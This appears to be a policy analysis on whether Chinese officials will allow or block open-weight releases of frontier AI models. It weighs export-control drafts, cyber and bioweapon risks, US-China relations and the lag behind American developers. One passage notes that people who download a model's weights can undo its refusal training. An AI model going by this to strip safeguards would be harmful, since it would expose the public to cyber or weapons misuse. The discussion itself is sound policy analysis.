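Webster doubts that fear of dissent would lead to a ban. The authorities could probably trace anyone who used an AI model to organise opposition, because they watch the main platforms and people in China have to verify their identity to reach a large audience online. Developers also train their models to follow political rules before publishing them. He adds that running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

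The point about hardware is weaker than the rest, since a dissident could get help writing leaflets from a small model on a personal computer. But companies already publish many small models and officials have not objected, which supports Webster's conclusion.

Webster thinks cyber risk could lead to a ban. An attacker might use a Chinese model against China's own infrastructure, or cause a disaster elsewhere that damaged China's reputation, and he compares the possible recriminations to those over Covid. But he does not expect officials to react to a high test score alone, because China was already vulnerable to the most skilled foreign attackers, and other attackers would need expertise, computers and a motive as well as a model. Officials would have to believe that there were people who had all three and were held back only by the limits of existing open models.

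Concern about biological or chemical weapons could also lead Beijing to block a release, particularly if a laboratory demonstrated that a model could help make such weapons. Even then, officials could instead require developers to remove dangerous information from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. Removing the data is the better safeguard for an open model, because people who download the weights can undo the refusal training.

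Webster also says that if Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, officials have that long to see what goes wrong in the United States and decide how to handle their own companies' next releases. Watching the American response might even make them confident enough to continue open releases with extra safeguards.

This works only if the danger becomes public and officials act within the lag. The ministry took more than three months to go from the reported talks to a draft rule, about as long as the general lag in early December. Formal rules could come too late, although officials could still privately instruct a company in time. If a Chinese developer took the lead, officials would get no American warning.

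Webster infers that officials found the released models acceptable. This is convincing for Kimi K3, because Moonshot announced the release in advance, while the ministry was already discussing limits on such models. The inference is weaker for models released the same day they were announced, since officials may have known little about them beforehand. It also doesn't show how close officials came to stopping any of the releases.

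Webster questions why so many people expect a ban. He suspects they assume Chinese leaders see threats much as Western AI safety researchers do. He thinks officials have not yet decided exactly how to balance openness against security.

### The October draft

The export rules proposed on 16 October are the best evidence of what officials want, because officials had to decide how to treat open-source AI when they wrote them. They chose the automatic licence, which is more lenient than the security assessment Chen proposed in May for frontier technology. It also seems more lenient than the limits on foreign downloads the ministry discussed in the summer. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reports that two lawyers who took part in the consultations spoke to Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster. They said the ministries had changed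 some of the AI controls after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The account was trying to reassure businesses, so it may have exaggerated how much officials conceded.

Both worries from July appear in the official explanations. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wanted to prevent loss of control over technologies and their improper spread, citing the example of AI-generated malicious code used against infrastructure. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the catalogue also needed updating to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

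Parts of the draft are consistent with a plan to stop open releases of the most capable models. EconoTimes reports that the draft singles out very large models and those among the world's ten most capable, and that it would restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Mythos was so alarming because it could find them. But these provisions do not prove that officials plan to stop open releases, and the ministries may have written them mainly for other kinds of export, such as installing a model on a foreign customer's computers.

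Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. That seems right, since officials have asked companies to report their releases without making them wait for approval. This lets officials learn more about what companies publish before deciding whether to restrict it.

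### Relations with the United States

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne. Neither is known to limit open models. But if the Americans used the channel to report a serious failure, Chinese officials would get some of the early warning that Webster's argument depends on.

American restrictions on Chinese AI could make Beijing either more or less willing to allow an open release. Cheung and Wang write that by July, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open models from particular countries. In October China's commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). If Chinese companies lost their American customers, they would lose less by closing their best models. But sanctions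 can stop a company from selling a service more easily than they can stop people from copying weights, so officials might see open releases as a way around them.

### If the model could do AI research

Webster's possible triggers all involve harm to China or its reputation. A model that could automate AI research would give officials another reason to intervene, because American developers have far more chips to use it with. Liang told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. If that is right, the Americans could run about 20 times as many of the experiments that a published model proposed. Officials, like the company itself, would have the strongest motive for secrecy if a Chinese developer built such a model first.

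Officials would also have to recognise what the model could do. Regulators who mostly check political content might not notice that the model had begun to speed up research, and a developer that wanted to publish it would have little reason to tell them. The draft's thresholds for size and overall ranking might bring the model to their attention anyway.

### Events that would favor each view

| View | Events that would support it | Events that would count against it |
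|---|---|---|
| Officials will keep backing open models | They allow the release of a Chinese model that matches Mythos at cyberattacks, or let releases continue after an attacker uses a Chinese open model to do serious damage in China | They refuse permission to publish a flagship |
| Officials will close the top tier | They require ordinary licences for the most capable open models, or several startups begin selling their flagships only through APIs at about the same time | They keep automatic licences even for a Chinese model that leads the world |
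| Officials have not decided | They keep changing the rules, or treat similar models differently without explanation | They publish a clear limit and apply it consistently |

One company closing its flagship model would be weak evidence for any of these views. Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and DeepSeek could withhold a model under its own risk policy. It would be stronger evidence if DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all stopped publishing their best models within a few weeks of each other, because they depend on open releases more than Alibaba does and would be unlikely to give them up together by choice.

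If officials banned open releases after a disaster, that would not show they had always planned to keep the most capable models closed, since they might have been undecided until then. There would be much stronger evidence of such a plan if they refused to allow a release before any disaster, while American companies were already selling a better model.
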